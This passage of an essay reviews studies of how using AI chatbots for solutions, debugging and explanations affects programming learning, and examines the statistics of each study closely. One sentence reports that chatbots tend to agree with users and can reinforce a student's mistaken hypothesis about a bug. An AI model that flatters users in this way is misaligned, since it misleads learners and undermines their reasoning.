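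None of these four estimates of the effect of access is statistically significant, and all are imprecise. They can't rule out a loss of 1.41 questions, but they don't support it either.

The gain in the number of exercises is more robust. Among people who used the chatbot at least once, access added 0.76 exercises in the first experiment and 2.62 in the second, but only the second gain is significant (p = 0.015). The two gains differ by 1.86 exercises, close to the 1.73 in the original comparison.

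Comparing students at equal progress also has a problem. Suppose two students each complete 18 exercises. One solves all 18 herself, and the other solves 12 and has the chatbot write the other six. The first student will probably do better on the final test, but she was probably also the better programmer to begin with, since she completed 18 exercises in 45 minutes without asking for solutions. The first test should measure some of this difference, but beginners who all score near the bottom of a test can still learn at very different speeds.

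Statisticians call this controlling for a post-treatment variable, one that the treatment changed. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, the chatbot shortened the time students spent on the tasks, so they did not adjust recall scores for that time. With the adjustment, they would not have been estimating the total effect of having the chatbot. In the German experiments, the chatbot changed how many exercises subjects completed, so the −0.312 and the 1.41 both have this problem.

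The overall figure of −0.195 per solution request avoids that problem, but it could still reflect differences between the subjects who asked for more solutions and those who asked for fewer. Subjects chose how many to request, and those who were struggling may have requested more. When the researchers added each subject's total number of messages to the analysis, the overall effect of solution requests disappeared (0.025, p = 0.906), and the effect at equal progress fell to −0.223 (p = 0.090).

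Lehmann and colleagues left the message count out of their main analysis because it was strongly correlated with the number of solution requests (0.81), which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. That is a fair reason, but it also means the data can't show whether asking for solutions reduced learning or whether people who needed a lot of help of any kind learned less.

The strongest conclusion from these experiments is that easy access to solutions lets students complete more exercises without improving their later performance to match. In the second experiment, subjects with a chatbot completed about 3.7 more exercises than those without. At 0.669 questions per exercise, that should have added about 2.5 questions to their final test scores. The groups' scores differed by 2, and about half of that gap was present on the first test.

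### Prior knowledge and the feeling of having learned

The 2025 version of *AI Meets the Classroom* reports weaker results from chatbot access for students with little prior knowledge than for those with more. This is reasonable to expect, because students who already know some programming can check an answer, notice an unfamiliar line and ask a sensible question about it.

But the 2024 version reached the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. In its analysis of the second experiment, subjects who had never used Python scored about two questions higher with access to the chatbot, while those with some experience seemed to score lower with it, though not significantly. About 80% of the 69 subjects had never used Python, so the comparison depended on about 14 people who had. I would not rely on either conclusion.

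Another result in the 2024 version fits the later conclusion better. In the second experiment, among subjects who had programmed before in any language, each explanation request was associated with an additional improvement of 0.62 questions, holding progress constant. Among complete beginners, the figure was 0.19 and not statistically significant. Beginners may have found the explanations hard to follow or not known what to ask.

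Subjects who had programmed before tended to request more explanations. Those who had never used a chatbot sent about six more solution requests than others, although there were at most a dozen of them. Subjects who used chatbots very often also asked for more solutions, so students don't seem to make steadily better requests as they use chatbots more.

The chatbot also affected how much subjects thought they had learned. After the final test in the second experiment, they rated their progress on a five-point scale. Those with the chatbot gave ratings about half a point higher than those without it who had improved by the same amount (p = 0.049). Each extra question of improvement went with a rise of 0.17 points, so having the chatbot raised ratings by about as much as improving by three more questions would have.

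This result is barely significant, but if it is right, students are poor judges of whether a chatbot is helping them, perhaps because they take some credit for the working programs it gives them. Lehmann and colleagues found no sign that the inflation depended on whether subjects had asked for solutions or explanations. A student who mostly asks for solutions may therefore not notice if she is learning less. The result is another reason to be careful with self-reports like those from Bogotá.

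### What students remember of the code

The German experiments tested students a few minutes after they stopped using the chatbot, and used a model that is now very old. In September 2026, Bergh and Vassar reported an experiment with a slightly newer model and a second test 48 hours later. They recruited 59 computer science students who were taking or had just finished their first programming course at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, and analysed the results of 55.

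Each student had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. The researchers gave 29 students ChatGPT-4.5 and the other 26 Google search with its AI features turned off. Students in both groups could paste in the full instructions. Afterwards, they answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code. They answered the same questions again two days later.

Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for students with Google. They did worse on the questions, scoring 41% compared with 53% immediately afterwards and 39% compared with 52% two days later. The later difference is large, at about 0.77 standard deviations. Neither group forgot much between the two tests, so the students with ChatGPT apparently learned less during the session rather than forgetting faster.

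For one question, students had to recall a line of code from their own program. Immediately after the session, 85% of the Google group did so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group.

The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the material, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 24.1 for the other group. The gap was widest on the third and hardest program, which took the ChatGPT group 5.9 minutes and the other group 11.4. Three students in the ChatGPT group finished it in under a minute. Both groups rated the later programs as more difficult than the first, but the ChatGPT group's reported effort rose much less. This is consistent with students noticing that the problems were getting harder and leaving the extra work to ChatGPT. But the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking less from the effect of spending less time on the tasks.

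The questions also measured something narrower than conceptual understanding, because they mixed general programming concepts with details of the programs the students had submitted. People can be expected to remember less about code they didn't write. Students also didn't have to write or change a program without help. A student who forgot her exact lines might still be able to write a similar program a week later, although a score of 39% is some reason to doubt it.

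Most importantly, the experiment compared students with and without ChatGPT, but didn't compare different purposes for using it. Bergh and Vassar noticed that 15 of the 29 students with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar didn't report separate recall scores for these two groups of ChatGPT users.

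Without that comparison, the published averages don't show whether asking for solutions affected recall. If the students who checked and debugged remembered as much as the Google group, the students who pasted must have averaged only about 27% on the second test, since the overall average was 39%. But if those who pasted and those who checked and debugged both averaged 39%, asking for solutions made no difference to recall.

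One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation went in circles, and time ran out before the student could finish the second program. The researchers excluded anyone who hadn't attempted the third program, so their analysis doesn't include this student. This is only one case, but it shows why a student with a deadline might ask for the answer instead.

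An earlier experiment found no such loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners with a Codex-based generator got much further in writing programs than beginners without one. When both groups later worked without the generator, they performed about equally well. A week later, the group that had used it was slightly ahead, but not significantly. The 33 learners Kazemitabaar studied were apparently this experiment's generator group.

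The two results may differ because of what learners did after they received the code. In the 2023 experiment, they had to modify programs by hand between the tasks where they could use the generator. This gave them regular practice without it and a reason to read the generated code. The Sydney students could submit the code and move on. The tests also differed. The 2023 experiment asked learners to write code and answer multiple-choice questions, while the Sydney students had to remember details of particular programs.

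If follow-up work makes the difference, asking for a solution may do little harm in a course where students must soon change the code themselves. This explanation would also fit Kazemitabaar's finding that learners who asked for the whole program at once did worst on the modification tasks, since they had the most left to work out at that point. But the 2023 experiment didn't test the explanation, because every learner had to do those tasks.

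Two other studies looked at solution requests more directly, but in both the students chose how to use the chatbot. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, 9% of the students who used AI mostly had it do the work for them. They handed in better essays than students without AI, but that advantage was gone a week later when everyone wrote unaided. This group probably had fewer than ten people.

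*LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* found that students who made more executive requests performed worse, while instrumental requests had no significant relationship with performance. It also linked heavier chatbot use overall to lower exam scores, but cautioned that this might be because students with less programming experience, who were already more likely to struggle, used the chatbot more. The best students in the class rarely used it.

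## Asking for help with errors

Rojas-Galeano and colleagues expected students who use AI as a debugging aid to understand programming better than students who use it for answers. Much of the advice to teachers is consistent with this expectation. *ChatGPT in computer programming education* (Baig, Yadegaridehkordi and Bokani, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of ChatGPT and recommended that it "should support debugging, exploration and collaboration rather than code generation".

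The evidence is less favorable for debugging help. In two studies, people who relied on AI to debug did about as badly on tests without AI as people who had it write their code, or worse. Both studies are weak, but a larger one also found no advantage for debugging.

### What debugging trains

A student whose program prints 10 instead of 14 first has to notice the failure, which means working out the right answer herself. Then she needs a hypothesis about the cause, such as a wrong test for even numbers or a total that isn't growing as it should.

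Next she has to find the cause. She could print `total` after each turn of the loop, which would give 0, 4, 4 and 10. The total changes only at the even numbers, so the test for even numbers works and her first hypothesis is wrong. The last value should be 14, so the fault must be in the line that updates the total. Finally, she has to fix that line and test the fix. A list with only one even number would be a poor test, because the faulty program also gives the right total for it.

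Finding a bug is usually harder than fixing it. *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which beginners struggled to think of enough possible causes and to pick the right one, while experts were better at both.

A debugging request can hand over any of these steps, depending on the reply. Here are four replies the student might get to the same message:

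| The chatbot's reply | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|
| The whole program, corrected | Test it, and compare the two versions if she wants to know what was wrong |
| "The fault is in the fourth line." | Work out what is wrong with the line, repair it and test it |
| "The fourth line replaces the total instead of adding to it." | Write a very short repair and test it |
| "What is the total after each turn of the loop?" | Form a hypothesis, locate the cause, repair it and test it |

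Error messages change this a little. Suppose she corrects the fourth line but accidentally deletes `total = 0`. Python will now stop and report that `total` is not defined, along with a line number. She doesn't have to notice this failure herself, but the line number is misleading because the mistake is a missing line further up. A chatbot that explains the message gives her most of the hypothesis, but she still has to work out where the missing line belongs.

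A reply that leaves more work to the student isn't always better, because the student may be unable to do that work. *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024) compared hints that ranged from general advice to finished code. General advice could be enough for errors in a program's logic. When students were stuck on syntax or didn't know what to do next, a worked example in code helped them more, partly because they found it hard to turn written advice into a program.

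Chatbots often give the first reply in the table. The one in the Japanese Python course usually did so when students asked for a correction. Students who keep asking whether their code is right also rely on the chatbot for the first step of debugging, which is noticing that something is wrong.

*Who's the Leader?* (2025), a preliminary study of novices debugging machine-learning code, warns that chatbots tend to agree with their users. A student who suggests her own, mistaken hypothesis about an error may therefore become more convinced of it, even though she did the thinking that debugging is supposed to train.

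### Fifty-two developers and a new library

The most detailed evidence on debugging requests comes from professional programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised experiment they ran at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program work on other jobs while it waits for one to finish.

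Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. All had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a correct solution to both tasks. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI.

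The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect is large either way, at 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The gap in scores resembles the one Bergh and Vassar found in students' recall, so it doesn't seem limited to professionals.

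The two groups differed most on debugging questions, which asked what was wrong with a piece of code, and least on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI getting more practice with errors. Those people ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI.

Fixing some of these errors taught people exactly what the quiz tested. In Trio, for example, a programmer has to write `await` before calling certain functions. If she forgets, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. To remove the warning, she has to learn what `await` is for. People with AI saw far fewer errors of this kind, because the assistant's code usually worked the first time.

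This explanation applies to everyone who had the assistant write code, whether or not they asked it to debug. To see whether the type of request mattered, the researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
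| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who repeatedly used AI for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest, doing worse than even those who had the assistant write everything. If the Bogotá hypothesis were right, they should have been near the top.

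People in the top three patterns of AI use did little or no better than people without AI. Those who asked only conceptual questions, and those who asked for code and explanations together, scored about the same as the group without AI. Only the two people who questioned the assistant about its code afterwards did clearly better, and two people are too few to draw a conclusion from. The 12 people in the top three patterns averaged 69% and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%, so almost all of the loss from AI in this experiment came from half of the people who had it.

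jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a critical blog post, points out that the debugging group is a problem for the idea that errors teach. These people spent the longest on the tasks and, jenniferplusplus argues, met the most errors, yet they learned the least.

Shen and Tamkin attribute the learning to encountering errors and resolving them independently. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions encountered many errors and fixed them on their own. If the people who asked for debugging help encountered as many but passed them to the assistant, they got the frustration of debugging without much of the practice. The paper doesn't report errors for each pattern, so their error count is a guess, though a reasonable one.

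### How much the debugging pattern can show

The reported effect size implies that quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so two random groups of only four people would often differ by 15 points. That is the gap between the debugging group and the people who had the assistant write everything. The data therefore can't show that debugging with AI is worse than having it write everything.

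Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap of about 40 points between the debugging group and the people without AI. Four people chosen at random would rarely score that far below a group of 26, even allowing for debugging being the lowest-scoring of six patterns.

But people weren't randomly assigned to the debugging group. They chose how to use the assistant, and those who were struggling had more reason to keep asking it for help. The group took 31 minutes on average, which may reflect this struggle. In both halves of the experiment, people who spent longer actively coding tended to score lower, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to experienced programmers needing less time. Anthropic says in its own summary of the study that the analysis of patterns doesn't establish what caused the differences in learning.

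It is also unclear what the debugging group did. The researchers sorted every message by type and counted 79 requests for explanations, 51 for code and only nine for debugging, a category that included pasted error messages and requests to check code. Yet they describe the debugging pattern as 5 to 15 messages per person, so the group's four members would have sent at least 20 in total. Even if all nine debugging messages came from this group, they made up less than half of what it sent.

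The researchers may have classified people partly by how they behaved between messages, which the recordings would show, or the figure of 5 to 15 may cover messages of every kind. Either way, "repeated AI debugging" seems to describe people who sent many different messages and relied heavily on the answers, rather than people who mostly asked about bugs.

The small number of debugging messages also weakens the paper's other evidence about debugging. Among people who had AI, those who devoted a larger share of their messages to debugging scored lower on the quiz (r = −0.41, p = 0.043) and took longer to finish (r = 0.43, p = 0.033). But there were only nine debugging messages, so these correlations compare at most nine people who asked for debugging help with at least 16 who never did.

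The setting was also unlike a programming course. More than half of the participants, whom Anthropic calls "mostly junior", had been coding for at least seven years, and only four of the 52 for three years or less. They were learning one new library, while first-year students are still learning basics such as loops. A beginner might learn more from having a bug explained, because more of the explanation would be new, or might learn less, because it would be too hard to follow.

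The researchers had also told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat 150 dollars regardless of their quiz scores. One participant in the AI group wrote afterwards that they had "got lazy", and another blamed the time limit for their habit of collecting code instead of understanding it. Students rushing to meet an assignment deadline may behave in much the same way, though those preparing for an exam have more reason to slow down.

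jenniferplusplus raises a further objection, that the experiment really compared people with tools to people without them. The coding platform apparently had no code completion, the feature that suggests the rest of a line as a programmer types, so only the people with AI had help with syntax. In an earlier pilot, people without AI lost so much time to syntax that just 60% finished, compared with 90% of those with AI. The researchers then added syntax hints to the instructions. Four of the 26 people without AI still didn't finish the second task in the main experiment.

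This makes the speed comparison hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't explain the quiz scores. People who lost time to syntax and never finished the second task should have learned less about Trio, yet their group scored higher.

### What students' grades suggest

Two years earlier, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education* had linked students' use of AI for debugging to poorer results. Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič, at the University of Maribor, followed 32 second-year students who were learning React, a JavaScript library for building the visible part of web applications.

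After nine weeks of assignments with chatbots allowed, the students had two hours to build an application for tracking TV shows. They could use Google and React's documentation but no chatbots, and two assistants watched to make sure. The researchers call the grade for this application the final grade, so the final grade measures performance without chatbots. Afterwards, the students rated their use of chatbots for code, explanations and debugging from 1 to 5.

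Using chatbots for debugging had the strongest correlation with lower grades (−0.360, p = 0.021), followed by code generation (−0.305, p = 0.045). The correlation for explanations was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.201, p = 0.135). Jošt and colleagues concluded that relying on chatbots for code generation and debugging could harm students' ability to solve problems independently, but that explanations might be a useful supplement.

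With 32 students, the coefficients are too imprecise to distinguish debugging from explanations. The plausible range is −0.628 to −0.011 for debugging and −0.523 to 0.220 for explanations, so the true links could be identical, or the one for explanations could be stronger. The researchers also used one-sided tests for a negative link, which halve the p-value. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.09 for code generation, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and about 0.04 for debugging.

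The timing of the questionnaire may have affected the answers too. To encourage honesty, the researchers gave students their grades before asking about chatbots. A student who had just received a bad grade might have decided that she had relied on ChatGPT too much.

In *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course*, Lepp (2026) asked 210 students in Tartu's Java course nearly the same three questions. She surveyed them in the 11th week and compared their answers with their results on two programming tests and a final exam, all taken without AI. Students reported using AI about equally often for debugging and explanations, and less often for generating code. The table compares her correlations with those from Maribor.

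| What students used AI for | Maribor, unaided assignment (32 students) | Tartu, second test (210 students) | Tartu, final exam (210 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating code | −0.305 | −0.179 | −0.140 |
| Debugging | −0.360 | −0.186 | −0.150 |
| Explanations | −0.201 | −0.181 | −0.116 |

In the larger class, all three uses had weak negative correlations with results, of about the same size. On the first test, the correlation was weakest for debugging (−0.127). With a correlation of −0.18, knowing how often a student used AI would barely help to predict her score.

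Lepp also grouped students by their combination of uses. One group of 32, which she labelled "smart" users after earlier research, used AI in a way close to the good use described in the Bogotá hypothesis. On average, they had used it to write code about once, but for debugging and explanations roughly every other week or more. They averaged 12.5 out of 16 on the second test, compared with 11.1 for the 37 students who used AI heavily for everything and 13.1 for the 27 who never used it. On the final exam, the "smart" users averaged 25.3 out of 33, the heavy users 25.4 and the non-users 26.6.

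None of these differences is statistically significant, but the groups were so small that only a fairly large difference would have been. The second test's results are consistent with a modest advantage for "smart" users over heavy users, but the exam results show no sign of one. The "smart" users were doing what Tartu's course materials had encouraged, which was to ask AI for help in locating mistakes.

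Both surveys also group students who type "fix it" every week with those who ask for a hint every week. If one habit harms learning and the other helps it, the average effect could be near zero.

Students who make more mistakes also have more occasions to ask for debugging help, so we would expect these requests to correlate negatively with grades even if the help did no harm. But weaker students don't always ask for more help. *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025) found that students asked for debugging hints more often than planning hints, especially on harder questions, and that the stronger students asked for more hints overall.

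### Experiments on debugging skill

Baig and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and recommend using ChatGPT for debugging, but the evidence for this advice is thinner than the number of studies suggests. Only seven of the studies were mainly about learning outcomes. The studies cited on debugging largely report that students find or fix errors faster with ChatGPT, which is a measure of performance with help rather than of learning.

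Even that benefit isn't guaranteed. *Not the Silver Bullet* (2024) gave novices six broken programs to repair. For each program, the researchers randomly showed them either the standard error message, an explanation by GPT-4 or one by an expert. GPT-4's explanations led to faster repairs than the standard messages in only one of the six, while the expert's explanations did better than both.

GPT-4 is old now, but a newer experiment was also discouraging. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) tested 103 people on Python errors, comparing the standard messages with two kinds of AI explanation, one that told people what to do and one that guided them towards the answer. They concluded that explanations that feel better to users don't necessarily help them debug better. Students' enthusiasm for AI explanations of errors is therefore poor evidence that they work.

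Hints about the bug itself can help more. *Effects of Hints on Debugging Scratch Programs* (2021) studied trainee primary school teachers using Scratch, a language in which users build programs by snapping blocks together. Trainees who saw automatic hints about common kinds of bug repaired more programs and took about 3.4 minutes less. However, one hint made experienced participants perform significantly worse. The study predates chatbots and measured performance while the hints were on the screen.

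Two studies measured what students could do by themselves afterwards, and both reported improvement. *Evaluating the impact of Large Language Models on problem-solving skills*, by Riztha, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (April 2026), reported on 87 students at the University of Kelaniya in Sri Lanka who debugged programs in four rounds. They worked on the same faulty healthcare program in the first three rounds, first without AI, then with a chatbot of their choice, then without AI again. In the fourth round, they worked on a new faulty program without AI.

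| Round | AI allowed | Errors fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare program, first attempt | No | 46.5% | 18 min |
| Healthcare program, second attempt | Yes | 100% | 8 min |
| Healthcare program, third attempt | No | 69.5% | 6 min |
| New program | No | 58.4% | 10 min |

The last row is the most interesting because students couldn't answer from memory. They fixed 12 percentage points more errors than in the first round and took little more than half as long. Every student group had reached 100% with the chatbots' help in the second round, so many students probably got most of the repairs ready-made. If so, getting ready-made repairs didn't stop them from improving.

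However, the study had no comparison group that practised without AI, and such a group might also have improved by 12 points or more. By the last round, students had already debugged one program three times, and people usually get better at a task they repeat. The new program may also have been easier.

The third-round result is less encouraging than it looks, because students had already fixed every error in that program with a chatbot but could fix only about 70% of them on their own. The difference was largest for logic errors, which are usually the ones that require real diagnosis. By a separate count in the paper, students fixed 17% of logic errors in the first round, 50% in the third and 33% in the new program, compared with 50%, 70% and 60% of syntax errors.

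The other positive result comes from HypoCompass, a tool that Ma, Shen and colleagues built for practicing the hypothesis step. The student plays a teaching assistant, and the AI plays several students who have each written a faulty program. The human student first writes tests to expose possible mistakes. For each program, she then picks a test that it fails and chooses an explanation for the failure from several plausible ones.

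If her explanation is right, the AI makes the smallest fix that follows from it and highlights the change. If her explanation is wrong, the simulated student says it is confused and points to a case where the program doesn't behave as she claimed. The AI writes the fix for her, but only after she has diagnosed the bug.

Nineteen novices improved by 12% between tests taken before and after using HypoCompass, and took 14% less time. Ma, Shen and colleagues measured only one small group, so part of the change could again come from practice. But HypoCompass shows that AI can write the repairs and still leave the diagnosis, the hardest part of debugging, to students. A student who types "fix it" into an ordinary chatbot hands over both.

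In *Designing for Novice Debuggers*, Kurniawan, Noller and colleagues (2025) say that many AI repair tools make students over-reliant and don't engage them in debugging. They designed CodeHinter, which combines AI with traditional debugging tools, to keep students involved in fixing their own code. Students in a pilot found it effective for fixing errors in how their programs behaved, but their opinion of the tool doesn't show whether they learned to debug without it.

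Students may not want this kind of help, though. *Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance* (2026) tested an assistant meant to teach students debugging rather than fix their code. It points them towards the bug and suggests breakpoints, places where the program pauses so that they can inspect its values. Only eight of 20 engineering students with little debugging experience used it during a 90-minute session. Students generally liked the idea, but some asked for corrected solutions as well.

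## Asking for explanations or feedback

In the German laboratory experiments, asking a chatbot for explanations made little overall difference to final test scores, even though a student who asks what `n % 2 == 0` means still has to write her own program and is presumably trying to understand something.

One possible reason is that a request only determines what the student is given to read. Students can learn by studying a finished program, or skim a clear explanation and learn nothing. If either happens often, grouping students by what they ask for won't reveal much about what they learn. Psychologists' research on learning from ready-made solutions, which long predates chatbots, gives some support to this objection.

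### What makes an answer or explanation useful

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution. Beginners often learn more from studying some worked examples than from spending the same time solving problems. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect, and John Sweller and Graham Cooper studied it in algebra in 1985. The usual explanation is that a beginner who is stuck uses most of her attention looking for the next step and has little left for noticing the general method.

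The advantage of reading a solution method shrinks as students improve and can eventually reverse, so that advanced students learn more by solving problems themselves. This is called the expertise reversal effect. Advanced students already know the method, so reading it again takes time they could have spent practising.

If the same holds for chatbots, asking for a solution should do less harm in a student's first week of learning loops than in her tenth. The little evidence there is suggests the opposite. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, the learners who scored higher on a pre-test gained the most from the code generator. Perhaps the weaker learners couldn't work out why the code was written as it was, because it came without the commentary of a textbook example.

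Self-explanation means working out the reasons for each step in an example. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) traces the idea to Michelene Chi and her colleagues, who in 1989 had students explain worked examples to themselves. In 1994, Chi's group reported that students understood more when researchers prompted them to explain. According to Shih and colleagues, it has been harder to get the same benefit from educational software.

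Chi later took a broader view of what students do with material. Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, ranked four kinds of engagement and predicted that students learn more as they move up the list:

- Passive: the student takes in information without visibly doing anything else, for example by reading an explanation.
- Active: she does something with the material but adds nothing to it, for example by underlining a line.
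- Constructive: she produces something that wasn't in the material, such as an explanation in her own words.
- Interactive: she and another person build on each other's ideas in a dialogue to which both contribute.

The ranking depends on what an observer can see. MIT's *ICAP Table* (2023), a version for teachers, warns that visible actions don't perfectly match thinking. A student who stares at a program for two minutes may be working through every line or thinking about something else.

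### One exercise, four ways to use the reply

Suppose the student with the even-number exercise gets this program from a chatbot:

```python
total = 0
for n in numbers:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        total = total + n
print(total)
```

A week later, without a chatbot, she has to multiply the even numbers instead of adding them. For the list 3, 4, 7, 10, the answer is 40. If she only changes the plus sign in the old program to a multiplication sign, it prints 0, because the total starts at 0 and stays there. She also has to start the total at 1.

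The table compares what might happen after two different requests. It illustrates the theory and isn't based on data.

| What she gets | What she does with it | What she can probably do a week later |
|---|---|---|
| The finished program | Pastes it in, sees 14 and moves on | Recall the rough shape of the loop, get 0 and not know why |
| The finished program | Follows the total through the list (0, 4, 4, 14) and works out why it starts at 0 | Realise that multiplication needs a different starting value |
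| An explanation of running totals | Skims it and copies the example at the end | Little more than if she had pasted the program |
| An explanation of running totals | Puts it in her own words, closes the chat and writes the program | Choose the right starting value and write the loop from memory |

A student learns more from a solution she studies than from an explanation she skims, so the type of request alone doesn't determine how much she learns. But it still matters, because a student who pastes in a finished program can stop there, while one who reads an explanation normally still has to write the program, using at least some of what she read. Even a carefully studied solution gives her no practice in writing the code herself.

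Students who ask for solutions often get an explanation too, as they usually did in Hamburg. What they learn then presumably depends on how much of the reply they read and think about.

### Studying the answer-giving hint

Tutoring software had the same problem years before chatbots. Many programs offered a sequence of hints for each step, from general advice to a "bottom-out" hint giving exactly what to enter. Some students clicked straight through to the last one. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* calls this a vivid type of help abuse, but adds that students typically study the last hint for some time before following it.

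Shih and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University suspected that some of these students were using the last hint as a worked example. They analysed logs from 39 students using the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program that presents geometry problems in steps. Its last hint gave the answer, so students only had to type it in.

The logs recorded only times, so the researchers had to estimate how long each student spent thinking about a hint. They began with the time between seeing the hint and entering the answer, and subtracted about a second for typing. Students may also think about a hint after entering the answer, which delays the next step, so the researchers added any time the next step took beyond the student's usual time for a step that followed an unaided one. For example, if a student takes 8 seconds to enter the answer and then 12 seconds on a next step that would usually take her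 9, her estimated thinking time is 7 + 3 = 10 seconds. They used medians so that a long break wouldn't distort a student's figure.

Students who spent longer thinking about these hints learned more. Among 18 students who used the ordinary version of the tutor, the correlation between thinking time and improvement was 0.48. The correlation for total time on the problems was only 0.23, so the result doesn't seem to come just from working longer. Another 19 students had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, and among them the correlation for thinking time was 0.41.

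These students all made the same kind of request and received the same kind of answer, yet they learned different amounts. That fits the objection well, but the evidence is weak. With 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.77. For the second group, the range is about −0.05 to 0.73, so there may be no relationship.

The students who thought longest may also have been more careful in general. Shih and colleagues point out that thinking time had almost no correlation with scores before the course. But many of those scores were near the bottom, so they barely distinguished stronger students from weaker ones. Students who increased their thinking time as they went along also learned more (correlation 0.38), but they tended to have started with higher scores (correlation 0.41).

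The researchers also did not compare these students with others who had worked out the same steps unaided. Their results suggest that studying an answer is better than ignoring it, but do not show that it is as good as working out the solution oneself.

The 2023 code-generator experiment did include learners without the tool. A week later, the learners who had used it scored 59% on writing code and 48% on modifying it, compared with 50% and 35% for the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the scores make a large loss from using the generator unlikely. For writing code, the data are hard to reconcile with a loss of more than about seven percentage points. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* therefore supports half of the objection, that learners can receive finished code and lose little or nothing, at least when they soon have to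 modify code by hand, as they did in this experiment.

### Reading the explanation and moving on

The closest evidence that explanations can teach nothing comes from Jin and colleagues' web-programming class, where asking a specific question but using the reply passively was linked to lower test scores. Specific questions included "What does filter() do?", and passive use included reading the reply and moving on. So this result partly concerns students who asked for explanations and did nothing visible with them.

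It also includes students who asked about an error and pasted in the fix, and Jin and colleagues didn't report the two groups separately. Their classification also has the weakness that MIT warns about, because a student who read an explanation closely, understood it and had no need to type anything would still count as passive.

One student in the class used narrow questions well. She asked separately how to add an item to an array, create an object and define a method, then combined the answers herself. Her approach was unusual. In 44% of the conversation segments, students were passive both in asking and in using the reply, and they tended to stay passive from one segment to the next.

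Some students apparently wanted to do better but didn't know how. Of the 91 who took part, 17 said they had trouble deciding what to ask or how to ask it. One wanted to ask "questions more geared toward learning rather than finding answers", and another struggled to find wording that would stop the chatbot from revealing the code. Students need to know roughly what they don't understand before they can ask a useful question, and this is hardest for those who understand least.

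### ChatGPT and a human tutor

In most programming studies, students have to write code, so they may ask for solutions instead of explanations. Penney, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes, Perceptions, and Interaction Strategies of Novice Programmers Studying with ChatGPT*, gave students a concept to learn and no code to write. Twenty students in introductory courses at an American university had ten minutes to learn about pointers in C, which are variables that hold the memory address of other data. Ten studied with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and ten exchanged messages with a human tutor on Discord. All of them took the same four-question quiz before and after studying.

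Both groups improved somewhat, but neither improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.111 with ChatGPT and 0.055 with the tutor). The gains didn't differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.74). With ten people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.32 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for ten minutes of study. They calculated that detecting a medium-sized difference would have required about 64 people per group.

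Penney and colleagues nevertheless infer from the result that chatbots alone are unlikely to boost learning. The experiment is far too small to support this, and it had no group that studied without a tutor. It also can't show that ChatGPT is as good as a human tutor.

The conversations are more informative than the scores. ChatGPT's replies averaged 295 words and the human tutor's 57. Over the session, students received about 1,770 words from ChatGPT or 226 from the tutor. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading all of ChatGPT's replies would take more than seven of the ten minutes. The students also had to type questions and say their thoughts aloud, so many probably skimmed the replies, and they can't have had much time left to explain the material to themselves.

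Students with ChatGPT also asked differently from those with the human tutor. Nine of the ten with ChatGPT opened with "What is a pointer?" or a similar question, and none described what they already knew. Six of the ten with the human tutor gave some background on what they understood or wanted. Half of that group began with the dangers and disadvantages of pointers, the subject of the quiz's only long question.

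A tutor who knows what a student understands can tailor an explanation to her. A chatbot could do the same if students told it what they understood, but they rarely tried. Only one student refined a request step by step, asking for a "simple example, start from basics" and then for sample output. However, several students said they felt freer to ask ChatGPT basic questions because it wouldn't judge them. This may help some beginners learn things they would be too embarrassed to ask a person about.

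### Self-study in an embedded systems course

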